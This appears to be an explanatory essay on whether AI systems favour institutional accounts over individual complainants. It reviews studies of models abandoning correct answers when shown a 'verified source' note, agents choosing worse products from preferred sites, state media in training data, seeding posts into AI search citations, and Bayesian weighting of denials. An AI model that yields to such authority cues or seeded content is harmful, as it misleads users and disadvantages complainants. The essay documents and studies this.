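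Models had no prior knowledge of the invented facts. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested models on facts they already knew. They gave eight models trivia questions with one correct and one wrong option, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. Then they asked those questions again with an added note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. Qwen3.5, for example, correctly said that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn when the note named Saturn.

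In seven of the eight models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers. The researchers also compared the note with a message in which a user wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" and gave the same wrong option.

| Model | Correct answers that switched after the "verified source" note | Effect of the user claiming expertise, relative to the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | almost none |
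| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | about three-quarters as large |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | about a quarter as large |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | about a fifth as large |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | about 85% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

The contrast is clearest in Grok. On a matched set of questions, the source note raised its rate of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the self-described expert raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the note raised the rate by 34.5 points and the expert slightly lowered it. Gemini-3.1-Pro ignored both, so a capable model doesn't have to favor the note. All of these models are at least one generation old, and the results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 differ too much to support a guess about how their successors would do.

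How authoritative the note sounded also mattered. In all five open models, "One source suggests the answer might be" changed the fewest answers and "According to the verified source" changed the most. The increase was sometimes abrupt. Gemma-4 gave wrong answers about 13% of the time after the hedged wording, 21% after an assertive wording that named no source, and 66% or 67% after wordings that mentioned a verified source.

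Institutions are good at producing language that sounds like verification. A hospital can write that an internal review "confirmed" its staffing levels, even if nobody outside the hospital has seen the review. A nurse who disputes those levels has no comparable phrase, because she can't confirm her own account.

The comparison between source and user is flawed because the note states its answer flatly, while the expert is only "pretty sure", and the two appear in different places in the prompt. Kumar and Chopra therefore ran another version on three open models, in which the note attributed the same sentence to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". The models still followed the source more often, by 20 to 50 points. The gaps had been 35 to 87 points with the original kind of wording, so differences in phrasing probably explain a good part of them, but not all.

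The effect also shrank when the claim arrived in a more realistic way. In one set of tests on four open models, a bare note led to wrong answers 83% to 98% of the time. The rate was 41% to 70% when the same attribution appeared in a retrieved document, which is closer to what would happen if an assistant found the hospital's statement in a search. It was 27% to 75% when the attribution appeared in a system message, where a hospital that runs its own staff helpline could put its version of events.

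### Deference to sources and agreement with users

Both notes push a model towards a wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra changed the models' internal calculations to test whether one underlying tendency explains both effects. If it does, training a model to resist pressure from users should also make it resist pressure from sources.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. The researchers averaged these lists over prompts with the wrong source note and subtracted the average over the same prompts without it. The difference is a *direction*, a pattern of numbers that tends to appear when a source has endorsed an answer. They found a second direction for endorsements by the user in the same way. If *h* is the model's list of numbers at some point and *v* is a direction scaled to length 1, they removed the direction with

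h′ = h − (h · v) v

where h · v measures how strongly the pattern is present. Everything else in *h* stays as it was, so if the model's answers change, the removed pattern must have played a part.

The table shows how removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source gave the wrong answer | When a user gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
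| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction barely reduced deference to sources in any of the three models. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction slightly increased agreement with mistaken users.

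A second experiment left both directions in place and changed only the part of the signal that differs between a source and a user. Shifting that part towards "user" in a prompt that cited a source removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two, with no change to the text. Shifting it towards "source" made the models follow users more.

The separation is only partial, since the source and user directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 would mean identical). In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. When Kumar and Chopra added a general "endorsement" direction to GPT-OSS during arguments with a persistent user, the share of conversations in which it gave up a correct position rose from 39% to 91%. They suggest that the models have a large shared signal that somebody has endorsed an answer and a small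 one for who endorsed it, though they haven't isolated the shared signal.

The method did not work in every model. In OLMo-2, removing an unrelated direction for the model's assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction. Gemma-4 followed the notes, but removing the source direction hardly changed its behavior. The researchers could not examine the internals of the three commercial models.

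Even if sycophancy and deference to sources are only partly separate, training against the first may not reduce the second. A common form of that training rewards a model for disagreeing when a user asserts something false. The model can succeed by learning to discount what users say. None of the examples penalizes it for believing a document, and much of its other training rewards that, because documents are usually more reliable than the model's memory. GPT-5.4 and Grok fit this explanation, since they resist the user and follow the source. But no models were trained in the study, and outsiders don't know in detail how those two were trained, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

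When the nurse asks an assistant about her own case, her account arrives as a user's message, while the hospital's statement arrives as a document the assistant has found. If a developer reduces sycophancy, which favors her, but leaves source deference, which favors the hospital, the assistant's answers shift towards the hospital, even though the developer has only fixed a real fault. A bystander who asks about the case wouldn't see this shift, because both accounts would reach the assistant as documents.

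Some evidence points the other way. Yuxuan Li and colleagues reported in "LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!" (2025) that models with access to a knowledge base tended to prefer what the user told them when the two conflicted. When Schuster and colleagues labeled one table "User" and the other "AI Assistant", the larger models mostly chose the user's table and the smaller ones mostly chose the assistant's, although every Gemma model chose the user's. Models therefore don't always favor a document over a user, and the word "verified" may account for much of the difference in Kumar and Chopra's results.

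A user's claimed credentials may matter too, but the findings conflict. Priyanka Mammen and colleagues (2026) found that misleading endorsements became more persuasive as the endorser's stated expertise increased. Keyu Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stated expertise had little effect on its own, and that claims in the first person had more effect than the same claims in the third person. If the first-person effect also holds in disputes, a nurse who writes "I saw the rotas" would sway an assistant more than a bystander who writes "a nurse says she saw the rotas".

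### Shopping agents, analysts and citations

Research on *agents*, models that search and make choices for a user, shows that a source's name can outweigh the quality of what it offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models look for products, hotels and academic papers on the web. They compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the search results. Every model favored some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

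The more informative comparison used items of unequal quality, where one met a requirement that the other didn't. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that chose only one item chose the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). They did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

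Song and colleagues then swapped the sites' names while leaving the items' titles and descriptions unchanged. In every model and domain, an item did better under the preferred name, by as much as 64.7 points. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

All of these sites are organizations, so the study doesn't rank institutions against individuals, but it suggests how such a ranking could arise without anyone intending it. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. In each pair, one shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. The training rewarded only quality, but afterwards the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good, up from about half before training.

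A model could learn to favor official sources even if raters reward only accuracy. On everyday questions, such as when a clinic opens or what a vaccine contains, the official answer is usually right, so raters would often be rewarding answers that match official sources. The model might then treat official status as a sign of accuracy, even when the question is whether the official source itself has lied.

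The shortcut seems to matter more when information is missing. When a product's price wasn't listed, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it usually has low prices. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Complaints nearly always involve missing information. If the hospital hasn't published its review, an assistant might assume the review is like hospital reviews in general.

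*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) also found that source preferences can completely override content. The preferences varied with the model, the situation and how the source was described, and simple instructions often failed to remove them. The paper took no position on whether such preferences are desirable.

An individual can overcome a low rank by sounding analytical. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The sources were an internal analyst, a senior colleague, an outside institution such as a bank, and a third party. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else and gave only a number, the models gave it little weight. When the analyst described a plausible method and added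 statistics, the models' estimates moved a quarter to nearly three-quarters of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure.

Across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics gave the analyst about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. In one version, the analyst claimed a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 customer accounts, which is impossible. Nearly all the models spotted this error when they reviewed the claim on its own, but they seldom objected to it during a conversation.

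These results suggest that models don't simply obey the hierarchy, since a lone analyst with a good methods paragraph could sway a model against a senior colleague and a bank. The nurse might do better to write that she compared six nights of rotas with the official records and found two extra names on each than to write that everyone on the ward knows the records are fake. But a hospital can pay somebody to write its methods paragraph, and Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that a model may not check the numbers in it.

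Citations and automated grading raise the same concern. Sunhao Dai and colleagues (2025) found in "Media Source Matters More Than Content" that a news outlet's political leaning strongly influences which articles models cite. Developers also use models to judge other models' answers, and Jiayi Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such judges for authority bias, among other faults. A judge that favors answers with official backing could pass that bias on to any model trained with its scores.

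### When the source is also the accused

None of these experiments involved an accusation. Registries exist to record birthdays, and the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights has nothing to gain from getting Sarah Kim's wrong, so most people would prefer its version to that of @GrantedMortal7505. A hospital that denies falsifying its own records has a great deal to lose, and the nurse has firsthand knowledge that an anonymous account repeating a birthday lacks. The experiments can't show how much weight models give such a denial, which is a separate question from how much they should give it.

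People make some allowance for a source's motives. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates how well models guard against persuasion, cites research in which people found scientific studies less credible after learning they were privately funded. A model might likewise trust a hospital less when it is defending itself. Or it might carry over the trust that hospitals have earned on other subjects. The birthday and trivia tests fit either possibility, because the official source in them had no motive to mislead.

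Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they add that private interests can capture institutions, and that marginalized people can be more credible than the official view where institutions reproduce society's inequalities. They conclude that there is no "perfect, context-free source hierarchy" that models should follow.

Complaints also differ from these tests in the kind of answer people want. A birthday question has two possible answers, so the model's choice shows which source it defers to. Someone who asks about the nurse gets a paragraph, in which deference could appear only in verbs such as "found" and "alleges". A measure based on choosing between A and B would miss that deference, because an assistant could write the paragraph without choosing a side.

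## Why official accounts fill the text that models learn from

The experiments on source ranking mostly gave a model one document from each side, but real disputes are rarely that even. A hospital employs people to publish its version, keeps it online for years and sends it to reporters, who copy it. A nurse may write one post and delete it when her lawyer tells her to. An assistant could weigh every document fairly and still lean towards the hospital, because more of the hospital's documents were in its training text.

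This imbalance can affect an assistant through pretraining, which shapes the assumptions built into the model, and through retrieval, which determines the text it receives before answering. The best evidence is about pretraining and concerns governments rather than hospitals.

### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces government text from the web into models' answers over six studies. The researchers began with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, all of which they call "state-coordinated" media.

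They first looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, overlapped so heavily with state-coordinated articles that human readers generally suspected copying. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the term.

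The overall share of 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia's own site. That comparison undercounts Wikipedia's text, because it includes copies of state articles on other sites but not copies of Wikipedia articles. Matching both by wording gives a ratio of 12 to 1 in favor of the state text.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA in *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment". Even a model that had learned to discount government news might not discount the same phrasing in these other sources.

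The second study tested whether commercial models had seen this text by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

For the third study, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on very little Chinese text, and trained copies of it further on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's answers almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model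 and the copy trained on general web text answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The comparison with unscripted news suggests that the scripting had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. But models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last, and in this experiment that was the propaganda. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it works in a commercial model.

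The fourth study put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. If Chinese training text is responsible, the Chinese answers should be more favorable to China's government. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each answer was originally in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% when it wasn't. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

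Finally, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to be more favorable to its rulers, relative to answers in English. This is a correlation, and people in those countries might write approvingly of their governments for other reasons. Waight and colleagues concede that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all.

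The commercial models in the paper were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3. The researchers acknowledged in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that these models had essentially been retired by the time the paper was published. They therefore repeated the memorized-phrase tests, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the 37-country tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the findings held.

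However, the newer models' rates aren't fully comparable with the old ones. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models could write up to four times as much text, and a memorized phrase could now count wherever it appeared in the output. The new country comparison, described in *Cross-National Audit*, also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6%.

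### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) have since measured state media far beyond China. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, they collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two large public training datasets. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets whose content a government controls.

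Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Governments did publish more, particularly around 2016, but the share rose sharply after 2024 because independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages for training. Their page count fell several-fold, while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. These figures use the 2025 classification of outlets; the 2022 classification gives a rise from 33% to 82%.

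The same thing could easily happen with complaints about companies. A newspaper that has spent six months investigating a hospital has good reason to charge for the article and keep it away from AI developers. The hospital wants everyone to read its reply, so it posts it on a free page.

All state media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages, so they probably have little overall influence on a model's English. Their share can be much larger in languages with less text online. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets.

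Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, using 720 questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to. In one setup, a model asked about Crimea in Russian could retrieve only Russian state media, and a model asked the same question in Ukrainian could retrieve only Ukrainian state media. The answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country had supplied the articles. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

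When the models could instead retrieve articles from every country that claimed the territory, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the answer key. The researchers tested four old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and have not yet repeated the test on newer ones.

The nurse's case looks more like the one-sided arrangement, at least early on. If the hospital's statement is the only document a search finds about the dispute, the results will contain nothing to counter its influence on the answer.

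### From governments to hospitals

Waight and colleagues write that their argument applies to "any large institutions", including companies, interest groups and religious denominations, but they tested only states. Even their supplementary non-media study examined childhood vaccination schedules set by national health bodies.

In that study, the researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, how many months old a child should be for a given dose. The most common answer in any language was the one on the US schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local answer about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and 16.8% of the time when 98% did. Text from local health ministries apparently had some influence, but the much larger volume of text that agrees with the US schedule usually outweighed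 it, even though each ministry is the only real authority on its own country's schedule.

The researchers expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of one kind of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. A hospital can easily be consistent, since its press office can repeat "patients were safe at all times" in every statement for a year. It doesn't meet the other conditions, because a few dozen pages in English are a tiny part of a training set.

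However, the hospital may have written nearly everything that exists about its own staffing records. A model will probably retain none of it from pretraining, so its output about the nurse will depend on what a search finds. Pretraining could matter more for a multinational company or a famous university, whose annual reports, news releases and recruitment pages have accumulated for decades. A model trained on these might treat the institution as generally responsible and well run, and a complaint against it as unlikely. No study has tested this directly.

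States can also remove criticism as well as publish praise, while most institutions can only do the latter. A company can't censor the web, although it can pay a complainant to stay quiet or threaten to sue.

### What AI search cites

For companies, the closest evidence comes from studies of the pages that AI search tools cite. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sources cited for 300 questions about consumer electronics into company-owned sites, independent media and review outlets, and social platforms such as Reddit.

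| System | Company sites | Independent media | Social platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 26% | 41% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | about 34% | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | about 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 39% | 50% | about 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 46% | about 8% |

All four AI tools cited companies more often than ordinary search did, and they cited ordinary people much less often. The drop in citations of ordinary people seems to be the firmer result, because *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) also found almost no social content in AI search but found that AI search cited fewer company pages than ordinary search did. In one of its US comparisons, company pages made up 39.5% of Google's results and 18.1% of the AI tools' citations.

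A company page may also belong to a company other than the one in question. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which relies on commercial tracking data, found that only 2.9% of citations went to the tracked brand's own website, while far more went to other businesses' pages. These shopping results may not apply to a hospital accused of falsifying records, because few competitors write about its rotas.

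An AI summary can cite a source but use little of what it says. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems. For a sample of the answers, they split each summary into single factual statements and estimated how far each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, forums and social media contributed 22.1 percentage points less than the average source cited for the same answer. Pages with a negative tone contributed 13.8 points less. Most complaints are negative in tone, and many appear on forums.

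Part of this gap may reflect document length rather than authorship, because the method tends to give long documents higher scores and forum posts are often short. Government pages also contributed slightly less than average, so the summaries didn't simply draw most on official sources. In GPT-4o-mini with web search, the effect of negative tone was too small to distinguish from chance. The queries were ordinary requests for information from around 2018, not questions about disputes.

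Huang and colleagues also found that pages with words of certainty or causation, such as "definitely" and "because", contributed more than others. That probably favors a press officer over an honest nurse who isn't sure why the two sets of records differ.

Other audits suggest that how much AI answers rely on official sources depends on the product and the subject. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited academic health systems and government health services less often than its ordinary search results did, and commercial health publishers more often. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) used one vendor's index of answers that mention large US companies and found that video and community sites received a median of 21% of the citations in AI Overviews and AI Mode, both part of Google Search, compared with 0.6% to 9.2% in ChatGPT,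 Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini assistant.

AI answers also have less room for an unusual source. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found an average of 4.3 pages cited per AI answer, against 10.3 in traditional search results. If the nurse's post is the eighth result, someone scrolling through Google might still find it, but an AI answer that cites four or five pages would probably leave it out.

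Independent figures on press releases are scarce. Writtenly Hub's *4 Million AI Citations Analyzed And Editorial Content Wins Every Time* repeats a marketing firm's count, in which press release distribution services received 0.21% of citations. Even if that figure is right, it covers only releases in their original form, because a newspaper article that mostly rewrites a release would count as journalism.

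### What never reaches the record

Some complaints leave no text for models to learn from. Many disputes end in a confidential settlement, often with a *nondisclosure agreement*, a contract in which the complainant promises not to discuss the matter. The institution usually promises silence too, and admits no fault. But a denial the hospital has already published can stay online after the nurse takes down her post.

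Nobody knows how many such agreements exist, because they are meant to be secret. Investigations sometimes uncover a few. In October 2017, the *New York Times* reported that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had reached at least eight settlements with women over nearly three decades. Until then, a search for those complaints would have found very little. The US Speak Out Act of 2022 stops employers from enforcing some nondisclosure agreements about sexual harassment and assault, but only those signed before the dispute arose, so it doesn't cover settlements.

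Courts also seal evidence. In a 2019 investigation, Reuters examined 115 of the largest product-liability litigations in US federal courts over the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them.

Unfiled complaints are probably the largest gap in the text that models learn from. Chai Feldblum and Victoria Lipnic reviewed research on workplace harassment for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2016 and reported that roughly three in four people who experienced harassment never spoke to a supervisor, manager or union representative about it. About 6% to 13% filed a formal complaint. Harassment may be unusual, since a nurse who photographs rotas has less to be embarrassed about, but she may also fear losing her job.

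An assistant can't tell a hospital that has had no complaints from one whose complaints are all confidential. If a patient asks whether anyone has accused the hospital before, "I found no earlier complaints" may be accurate and still mislead the patient.

Not all of the missing text would support complainants. People settle weak claims too, sometimes because a settlement costs less than a trial. Confidentiality can also keep an institution from responding in public. A hospital often can't discuss a patient's treatment or an employee's disciplinary record, even when that information would answer the accusation, while the patient or employee may be free to post about it.

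### Where complainants' accounts do appear

People also post an enormous number of complaints online, including reviews of their employers, Reddit posts about bad hospital stays and videos about airlines. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on politics, health and the environment, found that the assistants relied on social media such as Reddit as well as government websites.

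Individuals can sometimes deliberately get their own material into AI answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examined ten AI search platforms and found that many of their most-cited sites accept posts from ordinary accounts. When the researchers published their own material on such sites, it could appear in both the answers and the citations. A nurse could do this for free, but a hospital could do the same or pay someone to do it repeatedly. The researchers also bought a commercial service that appeared to offer this.

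Court records are another large source. The Pile, a training dataset that Leo Gao and colleagues released in 2020, drew about 6% of its text from American court opinions. These opinions often set out the complainant's story in detail. When a US court decides whether to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset, it has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so its opinion may recount them at length before anyone has proved them. The Pile also includes internal emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001, which a federal regulator had made public.

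News investigations can reverse the imbalance. After the first reports about Weinstein, other women came forward and newspapers around the world copied their accounts, which soon far outnumbered his denials. A model trained on that coverage could easily describe the accusations, but one trained a year earlier would have had almost nothing about them to learn from. The nurse's photographs could have a similar effect if a newspaper published them. Until then, an assistant's answers about her hospital will mostly draw on what the hospital has written about itself.

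## How much an official denial should count as evidence

An assistant that finds little except the hospital's own account may still be right to believe it. Official records are usually accurate, partly because other people hold documents about the same facts. A hospital's payroll has to match its tax returns and the invoices of the agencies that send it nurses, so a false entry could contradict a document the hospital doesn't control. Staff also create most records for routine purposes, before anyone has a reason to falsify them.

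Complaints are less reliable, even when the people making them are honest. The nurse, for example, may not know that ward rotas omit agency staff. Other complaints are speculative. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has reported that many complaints from professional representatives were withdrawn or abandoned, and that it rarely upheld certain types. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites figures showing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. An award requires penalties of more than $1 million, so many useful tips never earn one, but an office that believed every tip would often be wrong.

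Accusers can also be badly wrong. In the McMartin preschool case, which began in California in 1983, prosecutors charged seven childcare workers with abusing children. They relied heavily on suggestive interviews with the children and won no convictions.

An assistant can't investigate complaints, so it can't easily tell good ones from bad ones. It will probably be right in most cases if it always follows the official account. If it tended to believe accusers, anyone could exploit it by posting an accusation.

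These are good reasons to doubt the nurse's claim even before the hospital responds. Whether the hospital's denial should add to that doubt is a separate question.

### What a denial adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, keeps the two questions apart. It takes the odds that the complaint was true before the evidence arrived and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the complaint is true than if it is false:

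odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals face complaints like the nurse's and 30% of the complaints are true, so 300 hospitals are guilty and 700 are innocent. Suppose also that 95% of the guilty hospitals and 99% of the innocent ones deny the accusation. That makes 285 denials from guilty hospitals and 693 from innocent ones, so a hospital that denies the accusation has a 285 in 978 chance of being guilty, or about 29%. The denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, and lowers the probability of guilt by less than one percentage point.

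Suppose an independent auditor examines all 1,000 hospitals and clears 20% of the guilty ones and 90% of the innocent ones. The auditor then clears 60 guilty hospitals and 630 innocent ones, so a cleared hospital has about a 9% chance of being guilty. The likelihood ratio is 0.22. The audit is much stronger evidence than the denial because its result depends much more on what the hospital did.

An assistant would be wrong to give the hospital's denial as much weight as an outside audit. In this example, doing so would put the nurse's chance of being right at 9% when it is 29%. Few people would confuse a press statement with an audit if they saw them side by side, but an internal review is easier to mistake for one.

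All of these inputs are invented. The next table keeps the 30% starting point and changes how guilty and innocent hospitals behave.

| Evidence | Guilty hospitals that would produce it | Innocent hospitals that would produce it | Chance that the complaint is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 95% | 99% | 29% |
| Internal review that clears almost everyone | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Denial by a hospital that often admits mistakes | 60% | 99% | 21% |
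| Weak independent audit | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| Strong independent audit | 20% | 90% | 9% |

The final estimate depends heavily on what share of such complaints is assumed to be true, but the ordinary denial barely changes the estimate whether that share is low or high. If 10% are true, the denial leaves the chance that a complaint is true just under 10%, and the strong audit lowers it to 2%. If 60% are true, the denial leaves it at 59% and the audit lowers it to 25%. People who generally distrust complainants and people who generally trust them can therefore agree that the denial is very weak evidence.

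Repetition can make a weak denial look strong. If forty news sites reprint the hospital's statement and an assistant treats each copy as a separate denial, the estimate falls from 30% to about 8%, slightly lower than after the strong audit. An assistant can also count the hospital's good record twice, since that record may be one reason the estimate started at 30% instead of 50%, and the assistant may then give the denial more weight because of it. A record of admitting mistakes does justify giving the denial more weight, because it makes a false denial less likely.

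More generally, a denial is informative when it would be hard for a guilty institution to make. Legal penalties for false statements make it harder, and so do details that outsiders can check. If the hospital says that an agency supplied two nurses on each of the six nights, there should be invoices to confirm it, whereas "We reject these claims" gives outsiders nothing specific to check.

The hospital's failure to publish those invoices is weaker evidence than it may seem, because lawyers often advise innocent clients to release nothing. Suppose that 10% of guilty hospitals and 30% of innocent ones would publish invoices that seemed to support them. Failure to publish then raises the chance that the nurse is right from 30% to about 36%. An admission would be much stronger evidence. Under the original assumptions, 5% of guilty hospitals and 1% of innocent ones don't deny the accusation, so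 a hospital that doesn't deny it has a 68% chance of being guilty.

### How often investigators support complaints

Nobody knows what share of complaints are true. The nearest figures are *substantiation* rates, which show how often whoever investigated a complaint found that the evidence supported it. NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines and case management software, has the largest collection for workplaces in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations in 2025.

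Britain publishes figures on complaints against financial firms and the police. Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026) gives the regulator's data on complaints that financial firms decided themselves, and the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* covers the ombudsman's decisions. Police forces in England and Wales handle most complaints against themselves, under standards set by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC). The IOPC's *Police Complaints Statistics for England and Wales 2024/25* reports the results.

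| Type of complaint | Who decided | Share decided for the complainant |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports at work, 2025 | Employer | 44% in the median organization |
| Financial services, second half of 2025 | Firm | 55.5% |
| Financial services, 2025/26 | Ombudsman | 30% |
| Police, most formal allegations, 2024/25 | Usually the police force | 12% to 13% |
| Police, allegations under "special procedures" for possible misconduct or crime, 2024/25 | Usually the police force | 22% had a "case to answer" |

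The invented 30% falls within this range, but none of these rates measures how many complaints are true. The police figures mostly record whether the service was acceptable, so a person could describe exactly what an officer did and still not have the complaint upheld. In another 9% or so of formal allegations, the force couldn't determine whether the service was acceptable. NAVEX counts partly correct reports as substantiated and leaves out cases that closed for lack of information.

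The larger problem is that the accused institution often decides which complaints count as substantiated. Across the middle 80% of organizations in NAVEX's data, substantiation rates ran from 8% to 83%. That gap is too large to reflect only differences in how accurate employees are. Differences in what people report and how thoroughly employers investigate probably explain much of it.

Some arithmetic shows how little a rate of this kind reveals. Let *t* be the share of complaints that are true, and suppose that investigators uphold a share *s* of the true complaints and a share *f* of the false ones. The reported rate is then

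r = t × s + (1 − t) × f

which rearranges to

t = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

The published 44% rate is consistent with very different shares of true complaints. If employers wrongly uphold 5% of false complaints and correctly uphold 90% of true ones, about 46% of all complaints are true. If they uphold only half of the true ones, the share rises to about 87%.

Complaints of retaliation are even harder to interpret. Employers substantiated 16% of them in 2025. Assuming, as before, that investigators wrongly substantiate 5% of false complaints, 13% of retaliation complaints would be true if investigators recognized 90% of the genuine ones, and 73% if they recognized 20%. Investigators may well miss many genuine complaints, because a manager can nearly always give another reason for a bad performance review. But employees may also mistake ordinary discipline for retaliation.

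The median substantiation rate was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. Anonymous reporters may be more careless, or investigators may find it harder to get details from them. An assistant that treated the lower rate as a measure of honesty would penalize a nurse who stayed anonymous because she feared her employer.

Institutions that judge themselves don't always decide in their own favor. The financial firms upheld more than half of the complaints they received, perhaps because many concerned small sums. A bank can refund a £40 fee with little further consequence, but a hospital that admits falsifying records risks lawsuits and a regulatory inspection.

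In April to June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 26% of complaints, or 30% without those about commission on car loans, which shows that the mix of cases affects the rate. The ombudsman mostly sees disputes that firms failed to settle, so its lower rate doesn't mean that firms are more generous. The figures for firms and the ombudsman also cover different products, and the regulator, the FCA, leaves some consumer credit complaints out of its key findings.

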